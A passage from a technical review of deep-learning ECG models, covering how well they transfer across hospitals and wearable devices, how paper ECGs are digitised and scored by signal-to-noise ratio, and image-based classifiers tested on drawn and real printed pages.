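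ECG-JEPA ranked recordings best for atrial fibrillation on the handheld device, with an AUROC of 87.6% against RELAY's 86.1%, but with the transferred threshold it was no better than guessing. Much of the lost accuracy can be recovered easily by choosing the thresholds on hospital recordings reduced to lead I. This raised ECG-JEPA's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of cases detected and the share of non-cases cleared) to 79.9%, above RELAY's 73.7%. RELAY's advantage with transferred thresholds is thus partly due to the other models not having been adjusted for a single lead.

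No model detected premature atrial beats well. The highest AUROC on the patch was 57.9%, and RELAY scored 56.3%. Recognising such a beat depends on its timing relative to the neighbouring beats, and RELAY ignores the order of its segments. But models that use the order also did poorly, so RELAY's design cannot fully explain the poor results.

The device results support using RELAY only for rhythm monitoring. For infarction and most other diagnoses, the evidence for wearable devices comes only from hospital recordings with leads removed.

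### Leaving out a whole hospital

Developers with recordings from several hospitals usually estimate a model's performance by cross-validation. They divide the recordings at random into equal parts, or folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. The average score is a fair estimate for new patients at the same hospitals, but it is too optimistic for a new hospital because the training and test folds share the same machines, labelling habits and mix of diseases.

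Leave-source-out cross-validation makes each hospital or collection its own fold, so every test is an external validation.

Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, measured how accurate both estimates are. They combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources, three in China, one in the United States and one mainly German, with labels for sinus rhythm (the heart's normal rhythm) and 16 other findings. Each source in turn served as the new hospital. They estimated performance there using only the other four sources, once with random folds and once by leaving out one source at a time. Then they trained on all four and tested on the fifth. The error is the estimate minus the score at the new hospital, so a positive error means the estimate was too high.

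The table gives the errors in AUROC. The root mean square (RMS) error combines the average error with its variation across hospitals.

| Classifier | Average error, random folds | Average error, leave-source-out | RMS error, random folds | RMS error, leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (convolutional) | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
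| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random folds overestimated performance by 0.04 to 0.11 for all four classifiers. Leaving out one source at a time removed almost all of this overestimate for three of them, but made the transformer's estimate 0.03 too low. An underestimate is expected because each estimate comes from training on three sources, while the final model trains on four.

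The advantage is smaller for a single hospital, because an average error near zero can result from large errors that cancel out. For the ResNet, the RMS error fell only from 0.159 to 0.137, so a hospital that buys such a model could still find it much better or worse than expected. The averages are also uncertain because they come from only five sources.

Random folds may overestimate performance partly because they can put two recordings of the same person on opposite sides of the split, so the model may recognise the person. Most of the data came without patient identifiers, and the German source has more ECGs than patients. Leaving out whole sources also prevents this overlap.

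### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

A network can also score well by recognising where an ECG comes from. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. This shortcut works only if the recordings reveal their source and diagnoses are more common in some sources than in others.

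Both conditions hold in the data of Leinonen and colleagues. They trained a network to identify a recording's source from the ECG, age and sex, and it was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 42.4% for always choosing the largest source. They had converted every recording to 250 Hz and the same voltage range, so a common sampling rate does not hide the source. But recordings in one of the Chinese collections last from 6 to 144 seconds, and the researchers padded anything shorter than 16 seconds with zeros. The amount of padding therefore reveals some sources, and the network may not have detected differences between machines.

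Diagnoses differ just as clearly between sources. Sinus bradycardia, a normal but slow rhythm, appears in 38% of the recordings from Shaoxing and Ningbo and in under 1% of those from another Chinese collection. Based on the published counts, a model that ignored the heartbeat and ranked patients only by how common the diagnosis is at their source would have an AUROC on the pooled data of about 0.75 for sinus bradycardia and 0.66 for atrial fibrillation. At a new hospital, where every patient has the same source, its AUROC would be 0.5.

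This shows that the shortcut is available, but not that diagnostic networks use it. One indirect check is to compare networks trained on one source with networks trained on four. Knowing the source cannot help when all the patients come from the same one, so if networks relied on it, random folds should overestimate performance more with four sources. The ResNet's overestimate was indeed larger, at 0.112 with four sources compared with an average of 0.048 with one. For the other three classifiers, the overestimate stayed the same or shrank. A direct test would give recordings from one hospital the filtering and noise of another, and check whether the scores move towards the second hospital's disease rates.

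Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell, from DeepECG's 77 diagnostic scores alone, whether a recording belonged to the training data. It did little better than chance at separating training from test patients in Montreal, with an AUROC below 0.6, but its AUROC exceeded 0.95 for two outside collections. The scores thus reflect the source of a recording, although differences in how sick the patients were could produce the same result.

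### DeepECG outside Montreal

The two DeepECG networks were trained in Montreal, then tested on 881,403 ECGs from seven other hospitals and four public collections. One was trained only on labelled recordings, and the other on unlabelled signals first and then on the same labels. Both scored about 0.99 on Montreal's test patients and 0.98 on the data from the other hospitals and on the public data.

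These figures look far better than the losses of Leinonen and colleagues, but they are micro-averages. A micro-average pools the scores for all diagnoses and calculates a single AUROC, instead of giving each diagnosis equal weight. A model can therefore raise its AUROC just by giving common diagnoses higher scores. For example, if every patient got the same 17 scores for the labels of Leinonen and colleagues, in proportion to how common each label is, the micro-averaged AUROC calculated from their counts would be about 0.79, although these scores cannot distinguish one patient from another. DeepECG covers 77 diagnoses, including many rare ones, so the same method would probably get an even higher AUROC there.

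The overall average of 0.98 does not show how much worse the results were on the public collections for some diagnoses. For rhythm disorders, conduction problems and enlarged heart chambers, the AUROC stayed above 0.92 everywhere. For infarction and poor blood supply to the heart muscle, the network trained only on labelled recordings scored 0.984 in Montreal, 0.954 at the other hospitals and 0.867 on the public collections. Several of the public collections consist of recordings of volunteers from the general population or use labels from a different source, and the results cannot separate the effects of these differences.

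The outside hospitals may also have been an easier test than they appear. Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues trained a language model to turn doctors' written reports into the 77 labels and used it at all seven hospitals, which makes the hospitals' labels more alike than they would be in separate datasets. The network with unlabelled pretraining was also trained on signals from 70% of MIMIC-IV, one of the four public collections, so that collection was not entirely new to it.

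A smaller experiment shows why outside tests are useful. The researchers adapted four models (both DeepECG networks, ECGFounder and ECG-FM) to predict atrial fibrillation within five years from an ECG with a normal rhythm. In Montreal all four scored between 0.73 and 0.74, too close to choose between them. On MIMIC-IV the DeepECG networks scored 0.715 and 0.711, while ECGFounder fell to 0.62 and ECG-FM to 0.573. Pretraining on MIMIC-IV signals doesn't explain the difference, because the DeepECG network without it did almost as well as the one with it.

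### From 0.97 to 0.78

*Deep learning to predict left ventricular hypertrophy from the electrocardiogram* (Naderi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. Left ventricular hypertrophy is a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber. The team trained a network to estimate the chamber's muscle mass in 48,835 UK Biobank participants, using magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) as the reference. The AUROC for hypertrophy was 0.97 in UK Biobank but 0.78 in 1,423 participants of a German population study, the Study of Health in Pomerania (SHIP). Only 83 of the German participants had the condition, so the AUROC there is uncertain by roughly 0.06 in either direction, far less than the drop of 0.19.

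Naderi and colleagues gave their network an unusual input. They filtered out everything below 1 Hz and above 45 Hz, averaged each person's heartbeats into one typical beat for each of eight leads, and added clinical variables such as age, sex and blood pressure. Averaging removes most of the noise and all irregularity in the rhythm, so missing segments or a different recording length would have mattered little. Evidently, a model's AUROC can fall by 0.19 even when the lead layout stays the same.

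The cohorts differed in many other ways. The average age was 65 in UK Biobank and 52 in SHIP, and average systolic blood pressure was about 15 points higher in UK Biobank. Naderi and colleagues also name differences in ECG recording and in the MRI labels. In UK Biobank, 61% of participants had never smoked, while SHIP lists no one in that category and 79% as former smokers. SHIP's coding probably combines people who never smoked with those who stopped. Because smoking status was one of the clinical variables, the network may have received misleading input unrelated to the ECG.

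### Complete recordings only

As in any external validation, a drop in performance in these hospital tests has more than one cause. One is that labelling habits can differ widely between sources. In the data of Leinonen and colleagues, 26% of the ECGs from the American source have the label "abnormal T wave", against 0.4% in one of the Chinese collections, a gap too wide for differences between patients to explain on their own. For one source, Leinonen and colleagues had to estimate the sinus rhythm label with a statistical model, because the hospital's own labels did not state the rhythm of abnormal ECGs.

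The format, by contrast, hardly changed, since nearly all the recordings were digital files with twelve complete, simultaneous leads, usually ten seconds long. Leinonen and colleagues' networks did train with stretches of zeros, but these covered all twelve leads at once, at the beginning and end of the recording, whereas on a 3×4 printout the leads go blank at different times. A model that passes a leave-source-out test may therefore still fail on paper ECGs from a hospital whose digital ECGs it handles well.

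ECG-FM works on five-second pieces, and Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues suggest that it therefore misses the longer patterns needed to detect some rhythm disorders. Their closest example is first-degree atrioventricular block, a delay between the atria and the ventricles, on which ECG-FM did much worse than DeepECG. But this delay is visible in every beat, and five seconds contain several beats, so the length of the recording is unlikely to be the reason.

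The drops in performance from a new hospital and from a printed layout may also not add up. A network that relies on fine details of one hospital's signals could lose those details in either case, and the second change would then do less harm than it does alone. Researchers could measure this with existing data by blanking parts of the outside recordings to imitate a 3×4 page and scoring the same fixed model on the original and blanked versions.

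## Printed, scanned and photographed copies with known originals

Simulated printouts are cleaner than real paper, and archived paper ECGs usually have no digital original. Researchers can avoid both problems by printing a digital recording, damaging the page, and scanning or photographing it. They then compare the voltages that the digitising software recovers with the original, so any difference comes from the printing, the damage, the scan or photo, or the software.

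Reyna, Deepanshi and colleagues (2024), in *ECG-Image-Database*, describe the largest set of printed, scanned and photographed ECGs with known originals. They chose 977 recordings from PTB-XL and 1,000 from Emory Healthcare in Georgia, USA, drew each as a 3×4 page with a lead II strip, and printed the pages on a laser printer. They scanned the clean pages in colour and greyscale and photographed them with mobile phones. Then they soaked the paper in water, stained it with coffee and soy sauce, and ironed the sheets that stayed too wet. They photographed the stained PTB-XL pages, sealed the damp sheets in envelopes for six weeks so that mould would grow, and scanned and photographed them again. They also photographed ECGs on a computer monitor. The set contains 35,595 images, about 18 per recording.

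### Five steps from picture to voltages

Open ECG Digitizer, the free software that *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* introduced in October 2025, follows a sequence that many digitisers share.

The first step is segmentation, in which a neural network labels each pixel as ECG trace, grid, text or background. Its developers at Akershus University Hospital in Norway trained it only on synthetic pages made from Brazilian recordings.

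The software next corrects perspective, because a tilted camera makes the parallel grid lines on the page converge in the photograph. It describes each line by its angle and its distance from a fixed point. Stains or shadows can hide single lines, so the software looks for a whole series of lines whose angle changes steadily across the page, which is easier to find than one line. It finds one series for the vertical lines and one for the horizontal lines, then warps the picture until the two meet at right angles. This corrects for camera tilt but not for a curled page, where the grid lines are no longer straight.

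The software then identifies the layout by matching the printed lead names to known layouts. Each name it can't find adds a fixed penalty, so it usually picks the right layout even when some names are illegible.

Grid scaling then converts pixels into millimetres. The software adds up the grid pixels in each column and compares the totals with shifted copies of themselves. The match is best when the shift equals a whole number of squares, which gives the size of a square in pixels. The software cannot get the paper speed from the grid, however. Reading a page printed at 50 mm per second as if it ran at 25 halves the heart rate, and an unconverted sampling rate can cause the same error.

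In the last step, tracing, the software groups touching trace pixels into pieces. Where two leads overlap and form a single piece, it cuts the piece along the left-to-right path that crosses the least ink. It then joins the pieces into leads by linking nearby ends, with a penalty for links that run backwards in time.

Overlapping leads still often cause digitisation to fail. Wu, Patel and colleagues (2022) built an early online tool for scanned pages, described in *A Fully-Automated Paper ECG Digitisation Algorithm Using Deep Learning*. According to *PTB-XL-Image-17K* (Mehdi and Drigh, 2026), the tool's correlation with the true signal was 97% on standard layouts but fell to 60% where leads overlapped.

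Tall, narrow waves are hard to trace even without overlap. A simple tracer takes the average height of the trace pixels in each column. At the tip of a QRS complex, one column can contain both the rising and the falling stroke, so the average lies below the tip. Krones, Walker and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Combining Hough Transform and Deep Learning Approaches to Reconstruct ECG Signals* and found that it sometimes missed the peaks. A model that relies on tall complexes to detect thickened heart muscle would then receive complexes that are too short.

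### Paper speed and scan resolution

Besides the scanner's resolution, the paper speed affects the sampling rate of a digitised ECG:

values per second = dots per inch × paper speed in mm per second ÷ 25.4

| Paper speed | 200 dots per inch | 300 dots per inch | 600 dots per inch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mm/s | 197 | 295 | 591 |
| 50 mm/s | 394 | 591 | 1,181 |

Voltage resolution depends only on the scanner. At 300 dots per inch and the usual 10 mm per millivolt, one pixel represents 0.0085 millivolts. Reyna and colleagues recommend scanning at 150 dots per inch or more.

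A finer scan cannot add detail that the page lacks. Reyna and colleagues drew their pages at 200 dots per inch before printing them, so a 600-dot scan has 591 columns per second of ECG, but the original image had only 197. Paper speed matters before scanning because it determines how wide each heartbeat is on the page. A 90-millisecond QRS complex is 2.25 mm wide at 25 mm per second and 4.5 mm wide at 50, so a crease or ink line of the same width hides half as much time at the faster speed.

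### What a decibel score measures

The usual measure of a digitiser's accuracy is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the energy of the true signal with the energy of the error. If y is the true voltage at each moment and ŷ is the digitised one,

SNR = 10 × log₁₀( Σ y² ÷ Σ (y − ŷ)² )

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is reported in decibels (dB). A digitiser that returns only zeros has an error equal to the signal, so its SNR is 1, or 0 dB. Krones and colleagues call this a surprisingly strong baseline, and many digitisers have scored below it.

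| SNR | Error energy as a share of signal energy |
|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1% |
| 12.15 dB | 6% |
| 6 dB | 25% |
| 0.57 dB | 88% |
| 0 dB | 100% |
| −5 dB | 316% |

A trace with the right shape but half the right height scores 6 dB. Small timing errors can cost even more. If a digitiser shifts a wave of frequency f by a time τ, the error's share of the signal energy is

4 × sin²(π × f × τ)

Much of the energy of a QRS complex lies near 10 Hz. At that frequency, a shift of 10 milliseconds, or a quarter of a millimetre on paper at 25 mm per second, produces an error with 38% of the signal's power (an SNR of about 4 dB), even if the wave's shape is perfectly preserved.

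Scoring programs therefore shift the digitised signal to best match the original before calculating the SNR. PhysioNet's 2024 competition allowed shifts of up to half a second and 1 millivolt. But a single shift cannot correct an error that varies across the page. If the software misjudges the grid by 0.2%, a ten-second strip comes out 20 milliseconds too long, and its ends are still 10 milliseconds off after the best overall shift.

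A digitiser can also score highly while making an error that changes the diagnosis. For example, a simplified heartbeat might have a triangular QRS complex of 1 millivolt and 90 milliseconds, a T wave of 0.3 millivolts and 160 milliseconds, and an ST segment that an infarction has raised by 0.1 millivolts for 100 milliseconds. The raised segment contributes under 3% of the beat's energy. A digitiser that flattened it completely but reproduced everything else correctly would score about 16 dB, and a doctor could miss the infarction because its only sign was gone.

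Reyna and colleagues also object that SNR may not reflect subtle details such as the ST segment, and they suggest giving more weight to the diagnostically important parts of the signal. They expect signals to be good enough for training diagnostic models once SNR reaches about 20 to 30 dB.

### The 2024 Challenge

PhysioNet's competition asked teams to digitise images of paper ECGs, classify them into 11 diagnostic groups, or both. The public training data were the PTB-XL recordings with synthetic images. The organisers kept Reyna and colleagues' physical copies hidden for testing. The leaderboard used only colour and black-and-white scans of PTB-XL pages. An extended test added the photographs, damaged pages and monitor pictures. Both tables of top scores cover PTB-XL pages, not Emory's.

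Krones and colleagues won the digitisation task with 12.15 dB on the leaderboard but scored 0.57 dB on the extended test. The second-placed team's score fell from 5.49 to 1.47 dB. The best classifier's average F-measure (F1) fell from 0.82 to 0.73.

These pairs of scores do not isolate the effect of damaged paper. According to PhysioNet's *Results for the 2024 Challenge*, the organisers retrained the models between the two tests. The winner's two scores may also come from different models. After the retraining, the team's entry scored 4.93 dB on clean colour scans and 3.48 dB on clean black-and-white ones. The average, 4.20 dB, equals the leaderboard score of another model by the same team, which had trained on more images with more kinds of damage. The 0.57 dB therefore probably came from that model, not the one that won.

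If so, the harder images lowered the team's score by about 3.6 dB rather than 11.6. The second-placed team's results support this reading. After retraining, it averaged 5.48 dB on clean scans, almost exactly its leaderboard score, and its score fell by 4.0 dB on the full range of images.

The winning model had already scored lower on physical pages than on synthetic ones. On synthetic images of recordings held out from training, it reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 17.02 dB, which means its error energy was 2% of the signal's. On real scans of the same kind of ECG, that rose to 6%. Krones and colleagues had trained the network on pages that always had the leads in the same positions and one rhythm strip, and they suspect that it learned those positions instead of reading the lead names.

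PhysioNet also tested PMcardio, a commercial digitiser, which outperformed all the entries, though its accuracy also varied with the type of image.

### Good diagnoses from bad signals

Some teams whose digitized signals had a negative SNR classified ECGs almost as well as the best teams. PhysioNet thinks this is more likely because SNR is a poor measure of what matters in an ECG than because a classifier doesn't need the signal at all.

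*Dual Deep Learning System to Digitize and Classify 12-lead ECGs*, by Chou and González, uses separate networks for the two tasks. The classifier worked from the image, not the digitised signal, so its F-measure doesn't show whether the signal was usable.

| Image | SNR of the digitiser | F-measure of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Colour scan, clean | 4.1 dB | 0.779 |
| Colour scan, deteriorated | −2.2 dB | 0.777 |
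| Phone photo, clean | −4.6 dB | 0.697 |
| Phone photo, stained | −5.1 dB | 0.694 |
| Black-and-white scan, clean | −2.6 dB | 0.628 |
| Black-and-white scan, deteriorated | −2.8 dB | 0.582 |

Of the two networks, the digitiser did worst on phone photos, where the page is tilted or bent, and the classifier did worst on scans without colour.

Chou and González also found that their digitiser often attached the wrong lead name to a trace on noisy images, so a perfectly traced lead could get a very low SNR. How much this matters depends on the diagnosis. A classifier could still recognise atrial fibrillation from a mislabelled lead, but it could place an infarction in the wrong part of the heart or miss it. A single average SNR cannot distinguish a mislabelled lead from a badly traced one. Researchers would have to feed the digitised signals to a fixed classifier and count the changed diagnoses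 to find out which errors matter.

### Open ECG Digitizer on two kinds of paper

Open ECG Digitizer used its own set of copies from Akershus, made from the ECGs of 266 patients. The hospital's machines had printed each ECG on two pages of thermal paper. Every page was scanned at 600 dots per inch and photographed with two phones, which gave 1,596 images. The original signals came from the hospital's database. The average SNR was 19.65 dB for the scans, 12.19 dB for the OnePlus photos and 10.47 dB for the iPhone photos.

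Uneven light, motion blur and paper that doesn't lie flat are more likely causes of the photos' lower scores than low resolution. If the page filled the frame, the iPhone's picture had nearly 490 pixels per inch. The developers found that low-scoring traces were often slightly misaligned in time but had no obvious errors of shape.

PhysioNet's organisers then ran the software on the physical copies from the Challenge. The table compares its scores with the two leading teams' scores after retraining. "Below 0" means the output scored worse than all zeros would.

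| Image | Open ECG Digitizer | 2024 winner | 2024 second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour scan, clean | 7.34 dB | 4.93 dB | 6.22 dB |
| Black-and-white scan, clean | 7.24 dB | 3.48 dB | 4.74 dB |
| Colour scan, deteriorated | 1.82 dB | 0.51 dB | 0.91 dB |
| Black-and-white scan, deteriorated | 1.73 dB | 0.51 dB | 0.36 dB |
| Phone photo, clean | 1.05 dB | Below 0 | Below 0 |
| Phone photo, stained | 2.03 dB | Below 0 | Below 0 |
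| Phone photo, deteriorated | 1.59 dB | Below 0 | 0.81 dB |
| Photo of a monitor | 2.11 dB | Below 0 | 0.12 dB |

Open ECG Digitizer had the highest score for every type of image and was the first with a positive score on all of them. But the column for the leaderboard winner probably reports results for that team's weaker model. The model that won the leaderboard scored 12.15 dB on clean scans, well above 7.34 dB.

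Stained pages scored higher than clean ones in the phone photos, which the stains cannot explain. Reyna and colleagues photographed the clean pages in an office with several phones and the stained ones with a single phone, partly in daylight, so differences between the rows reflect cameras and lighting as well as damage.

The results differ more between hospitals than between most types of image. Clean scans scored 19.65 dB at Akershus and 7.34 dB on the Challenge pages, although the software had trained on the Challenge's layout and not on the Norwegian one. The developers point to the paper speed, which was 50 mm per second at Akershus and 25 in the Challenge. By the formula for timing errors, a displacement of a quarter of a millimetre is 10 milliseconds on the slower paper and 5 on the faster, which raises the SNR at 10 Hz from about 4 to 10 dB. Paper speed could explain roughly half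 of the 12 dB gap if most of the error came from misplaced traces. The rest may come from differences in the pages, since the Norwegian ones came straight from an ECG machine and spread the twelve leads over two sheets, leaving more room for each trace.

### New gaps in the digitised signal

When Open ECG Digitizer cannot follow a trace, it marks the affected points as missing instead of rejecting the image. In one Akershus scan, part of lead III ran off the paper. In another image, noise in V5 extended into the neighbouring leads, and several of them had gaps after digitization.

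These gaps were rare, averaging 0.21% of all values, or about a quarter of a lead-second per ECG. The average is a poor guide to a single patient's loss, because one failed lead removes as much signal as scattered losses in dozens of other ECGs. The gaps also fall in irregular places, unlike the fixed gaps of a 3×4 page.

The value the software writes into missing segments also matters, because a model such as PatchECG would process zeros as a flat line. *Digitizing Paper ECGs at Scale* describes the missing values as marked "not a number", but in one sentence as set to zero. The developers suggest filling some gaps, such as the missing part of lead III, with the limb-lead formulas.

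The scoring rules also affect how a digitiser should treat difficult stretches. The 2024 Challenge excluded missing values from the error, then reduced the SNR in proportion to the missing share. A digitiser that returned 90% of a lead at 12 dB would score 10.8, but deleting half of a lead with an SNR of −4 dB would raise its score to −2. The rule therefore rewards deleting bad traces, which makes sense only if the diagnostic model can handle gaps.

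### Training on physical copies

PhysioNet repeated the digitisation task on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, because signal extraction remained "a largely unsolved problem" (*Announcing the PhysioNet-Kaggle Challenge*). This time the training data included images of physical printouts. The competition offered $50,000 in prizes and attracted 1,424 teams, according to Albumentations' *PhysioNet* page.

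Scores rose sharply. The entry documented in *Paper to Pulse* scored 19.74 dB on the hidden test images but placed only 24th. *End-to-End ECG Digitisation with Soft Segmentation and BiLSTM Signal Reconstruction*, by McIntosh, Lashgari and colleagues, describes a pipeline trained on the public images and tested on 1,323 pictures of 147 recordings kept out of training. It reached 16.89 dB, with similar results for every type of damage. The pipeline replaces the tracing rules with a network that processes the page column by column in both directions, so it can use the trace on either side of a stain.

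McIntosh and colleagues call the images synthetic and say real scans and photographs remain to be tested. But the nine versions of each recording match those that Reyna and colleagues produced by printing, staining and photographing, so the test was probably more realistic than McIntosh and colleagues suggest.

*How Robust Are ECG Image Digitizers to Image Damage?* (Qasmi and Ali) compares three methods on the same public images. A classical tracer without learning scored −4.83 dB, and flattening the page first raised its score only to −3.37 dB. Flattening improved results on phone photos but worsened them on clean pages, because errors in locating the grid distorted pages that were already flat. A neural network that worked on the flattened page scored 25.56 dB, and its scores ranged from 25.24 to 25.70 dB across five types of image.

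That last result is probably too high. Qasmi and Ali built the network from pretrained parts of leading competition entries, which were trained on the same 977 recordings. The network may therefore have been tested on pages it had trained on, which would also explain why it scored about 6 dB higher than a strong entry scored on the hidden images.

The Kaggle scores are also not directly comparable with those of 2024. According to Qasmi and Ali, the new metric averages the energy ratios before converting them to decibels, so the best images dominate the score. If a digitiser scores 30 dB on one image and 0 dB on another, the average of the two scores is 15 dB, but the ratios are 1,000 and 1, and their average converts to 27 dB. A digitiser can therefore fail on half the pages and still get an excellent score. McIntosh and colleagues' results are more reassuring on this point, since their scores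 varied by only about 3 dB around the average.

Even so, a change of metric is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The training data now resembled the test images, and a similar match had also helped the waveform models in Boston. However, all the public images show the same 3×4 layout with a lead II strip, and McIntosh and colleagues designed their software for those four rows, which it cuts into fixed quarters. Their method would need changes before it could process a 6×2 page.

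### From signals to diagnoses

Few studies have measured what digitisation does to a diagnosis. *Paper to Pulse* comes closest, by testing standard ECG measurements. It rendered 200 recordings from LUDB, a public collection, as synthetic pages, digitised them, and ran the same measuring software on lead II of the original and digitised signals. The average difference was 0.17 beats a minute for heart rate, 7 milliseconds for the width of the QRS complex and 10 milliseconds for the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. The two timing errors are small compared with the width of a normal QRS complex. However, lead II had a full ten-second strip on the page, and the test did not include ST-segment height.

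The same developers tried to improve the signals by forcing the six limb leads to obey the limb-lead formulas. This lowered the SNR by 2.0 dB, probably because the formulas spread one lead's timing error to the others. Qasmi and Ali describe a version that applies the formulas only when the leads already nearly agree, which raised the SNR by 0.06 dB.

*Digitizing ECG image* separated the effect of digitisation from that of the layout. It used 230 people who had both a digital ECG and a printed one, which the researchers scanned. They compared measurements on averaged heartbeats from simultaneous digital leads, asynchronous digital leads, and asynchronous leads recovered from the scan. The measurements disagreed because the leads were asynchronous, not because they had been digitised. This agrees with the Boston study, where digitisation errors did little harm. The pages in both studies were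 in good condition.

*Benchmarking Signal Reconstruction Pipelines Against Direct Visual Feature Extraction for Digitized ECGs* compared a waveform model on reconstructed signals with image models. The waveform model estimated age with an average error of 9.1 years, against more than 14.3 for the image models. It also predicted sex and disease better. This shows that reconstructed signals keep useful information, but the comparison left out the native signals, so it does not show how much was lost. The image models were also general-purpose networks, unlike the Boston network that Sau and colleagues had trained for its task.

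Qasmi and Ali write that no study has linked the SNR for a given type of damage to diagnostic accuracy. The copies from the Challenge would make such a study possible, because each has a diagnosis and an original signal. Researchers could test one fixed classifier on the complete recording, the same recording blanked to a 3×4 page, and the signal recovered from each copy. The difference in accuracy between the complete and blanked recordings would show the effect of the layout, and the difference between the blanked recording and the recovered signal would show the effect of digitisation for each kind of damage.

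### Real damage, made in a laboratory

The stains, mould and camera angles in these tests are real, but researchers produced them on purpose within a few weeks. The Challenge pages lack handwritten notes and patient details over the traces, and they came from one model of laser printer, while many archives hold thermal paper, which fades. The photographers aimed for pictures that people who know ECGs would accept, so the set contains few of the careless photos that a busy clinic might send.

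Nearly all the results above also rest on one dataset, PTB-XL, which supplied the original signals for the leaderboard, the extended test and the public Kaggle images. A digitiser trained on PTB-XL pages may have learned the typical shapes of those recordings, so Reyna and colleagues' 1,000 Emory recordings are a better test of how well it works on others.

The Akershus pages avoid some of these limits because a hospital's own machines printed them, but the pages were new, clean and all from one cardiology department. Other hospitals can repeat the test on their own paper ECGs if they still have some of the digital originals. At Akershus, 266 ECGs were enough to detect a difference of more than 7 dB between a flatbed scanner and a phone.

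## Models that read the image, tested on other hospitals' images

An image model avoids digitisation errors, but it has to cope with every way a page can look, and few hospitals have enough labelled paper ECGs to train one on real pages. Sangha, Mortazavi and colleagues at Yale (2022) addressed this shortage in *Automated multilabel diagnosis on electrocardiographic images and signals* by using plotting software to turn 2,228,236 digital ECGs from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais into images. They then trained a network designed for and pretrained on photographs to detect six rhythm and conduction disorders and the patient's sex.

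### One signal drawn as several pages

A network that trains on several page layouts cannot succeed by memorising where a lead usually appears, because the diagnosis stays the same in every layout. In the main training set, 40% of the pages were 3×4 with a rhythm strip of lead I, and 40% were 6×2. The rest used the same two layouts with the chest leads on the left and the limb leads on the right. A second set contained only ordinary 3×4 pages, but the recordings started at a random point in the heartbeat and the pages came in three colour schemes. The software also rotated every picture by up to 10 degrees in either direction.

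Unlike real printouts, these pages contain only five seconds of each recording, though this is not apparent in the images. Five seconds cannot fill four successive columns of 2.5 seconds, so some columns must show the same heartbeats. Sangha and colleagues made the ten-second rhythm strip by repeating the five seconds, which means the network never trained on ten seconds of unrepeated rhythm.

On new Brazilian patients, the image model's average AUROC for the six disorders, weighted by how common each one is, was 0.99 for both 3×4 and 6×2 pages. On PTB-XL, also drawn as pages, it was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a waveform model that received five simultaneous seconds of all twelve leads. Sangha and colleagues have no definite explanation for why the image model did better, but suggest that pictures may represent some spatial information better. However, the software drew the pictures from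 the same signals, so they cannot contain extra information about the heart. The waveform model was probably just weaker, since its AUROC for sex on PTB-XL was also lower, at 0.74 against 0.90 for the image model.

The network shrinks every page to 300 × 300 pixels. A ten-second recording printed across the page therefore gets at most 30 pixels per second, so a 90-millisecond QRS complex is under three pixels wide. A printed letter 2 mm wide covers about two pixels, which makes the lead names hard to read. Sangha and colleagues intended the network to identify leads by their printed names, as a doctor does. It may instead recognise them by their shapes and neighbours, since aVR is normally upside down and the main upward spike usually grows from V1 towards V5. Swapping the printed names without moving the traces would show which clue the network uses. This matters for pages in the Cabrera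 sequence, which the training set did not include.

### The page as a clue to the diagnosis

Zhang and colleagues object that image models rely on the background. This objection is most serious for networks trained on pages that a hospital produced itself. In *Identifying Hypertrophic or Dilated Cardiomyopathy*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 535 ECG images from patients with heart muscle disease and 2,314 from healthy people at their hospital's Health Check Center. If the two groups' ECGs were recorded on different machines or printed with different settings, a network could tell the groups apart by the grid or the font.

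Drawing the pages removes this clue if the software chooses the layout and colours without regard to the diagnosis. Sangha, Nargesi and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction From Electrocardiographic Images* that the Yale group did this for its next model. The grid is then equally common among sick and healthy patients, so a network gains nothing by using it. The signal still contains clues to its source, however, because the software also draws each machine's noise.

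The group's other response is a heat map made with Grad-CAM. This method measures how strongly each filter in the network's last set of filters affects the score for one diagnosis, then adds the filters' outputs together, weighted by those effects. Areas with high totals contributed most to the diagnosis.

The heat maps are more convincing for the 2023 model, which detects a weakly pumping left ventricle. The hottest area was around V2 and V3 in all four training layouts. One layout puts the chest leads in the first two columns, so the hot area moved across the page with the leads. A network that relied on a fixed part of the page would not produce this pattern.

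The 2022 heat maps are less consistent. For right bundle branch block, a delay in activating the right ventricle, the most important leads were V1 to V3 on 6×2 pages but V4 and V5 on 3×4 pages. For left bundle branch block, they were V4 and V5 on 6×2 pages and V6 on 3×4 pages. Sangha and colleagues conclude that the network uses the same information as human readers. The maps only loosely support that conclusion, since a doctor would look for the same disorder in the same leads in either layout.

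Heat maps are also too coarse to settle the objection. For a 300 × 300 picture, the map has only 10 × 10 cells, each about a second wide. A highlighted cell over V2 could reflect the trace, the grid behind it or the printed lead name beside it. The published maps average only the 25 or 100 most confident positive predictions, and they show little about rhythm disorders, whose signs are spread over the whole page. A simpler test would erase the traces and score the empty pages, where any AUROC above 0.5 would have to come from the background.

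### Sixty-four pages from Missouri

Tests on drawn pages can show that a network copes with new patients, but not that it copes with a hospital's own paper and print settings. To test this, the 2022 study used 64 ECG images from Lake Regional, a rural hospital in Osage Beach, Missouri. The pages looked like the 3×4 training pages but had V1 instead of lead I in the rhythm strip, vertical lines between the leads, black traces, and varying grids and lead-name fonts. The network did not train on any of these images.

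The weighted AUROC was 0.98, the same as on PTB-XL, but Sangha and colleagues had collected only 8 to 10 ECGs for each of the six disorders, plus some normal ones. The network detected 9 of 10 cases of sinus tachycardia, a fast but otherwise normal rhythm, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. The selection also made the task easier because it left out other conditions that might be mistaken for the six disorders.

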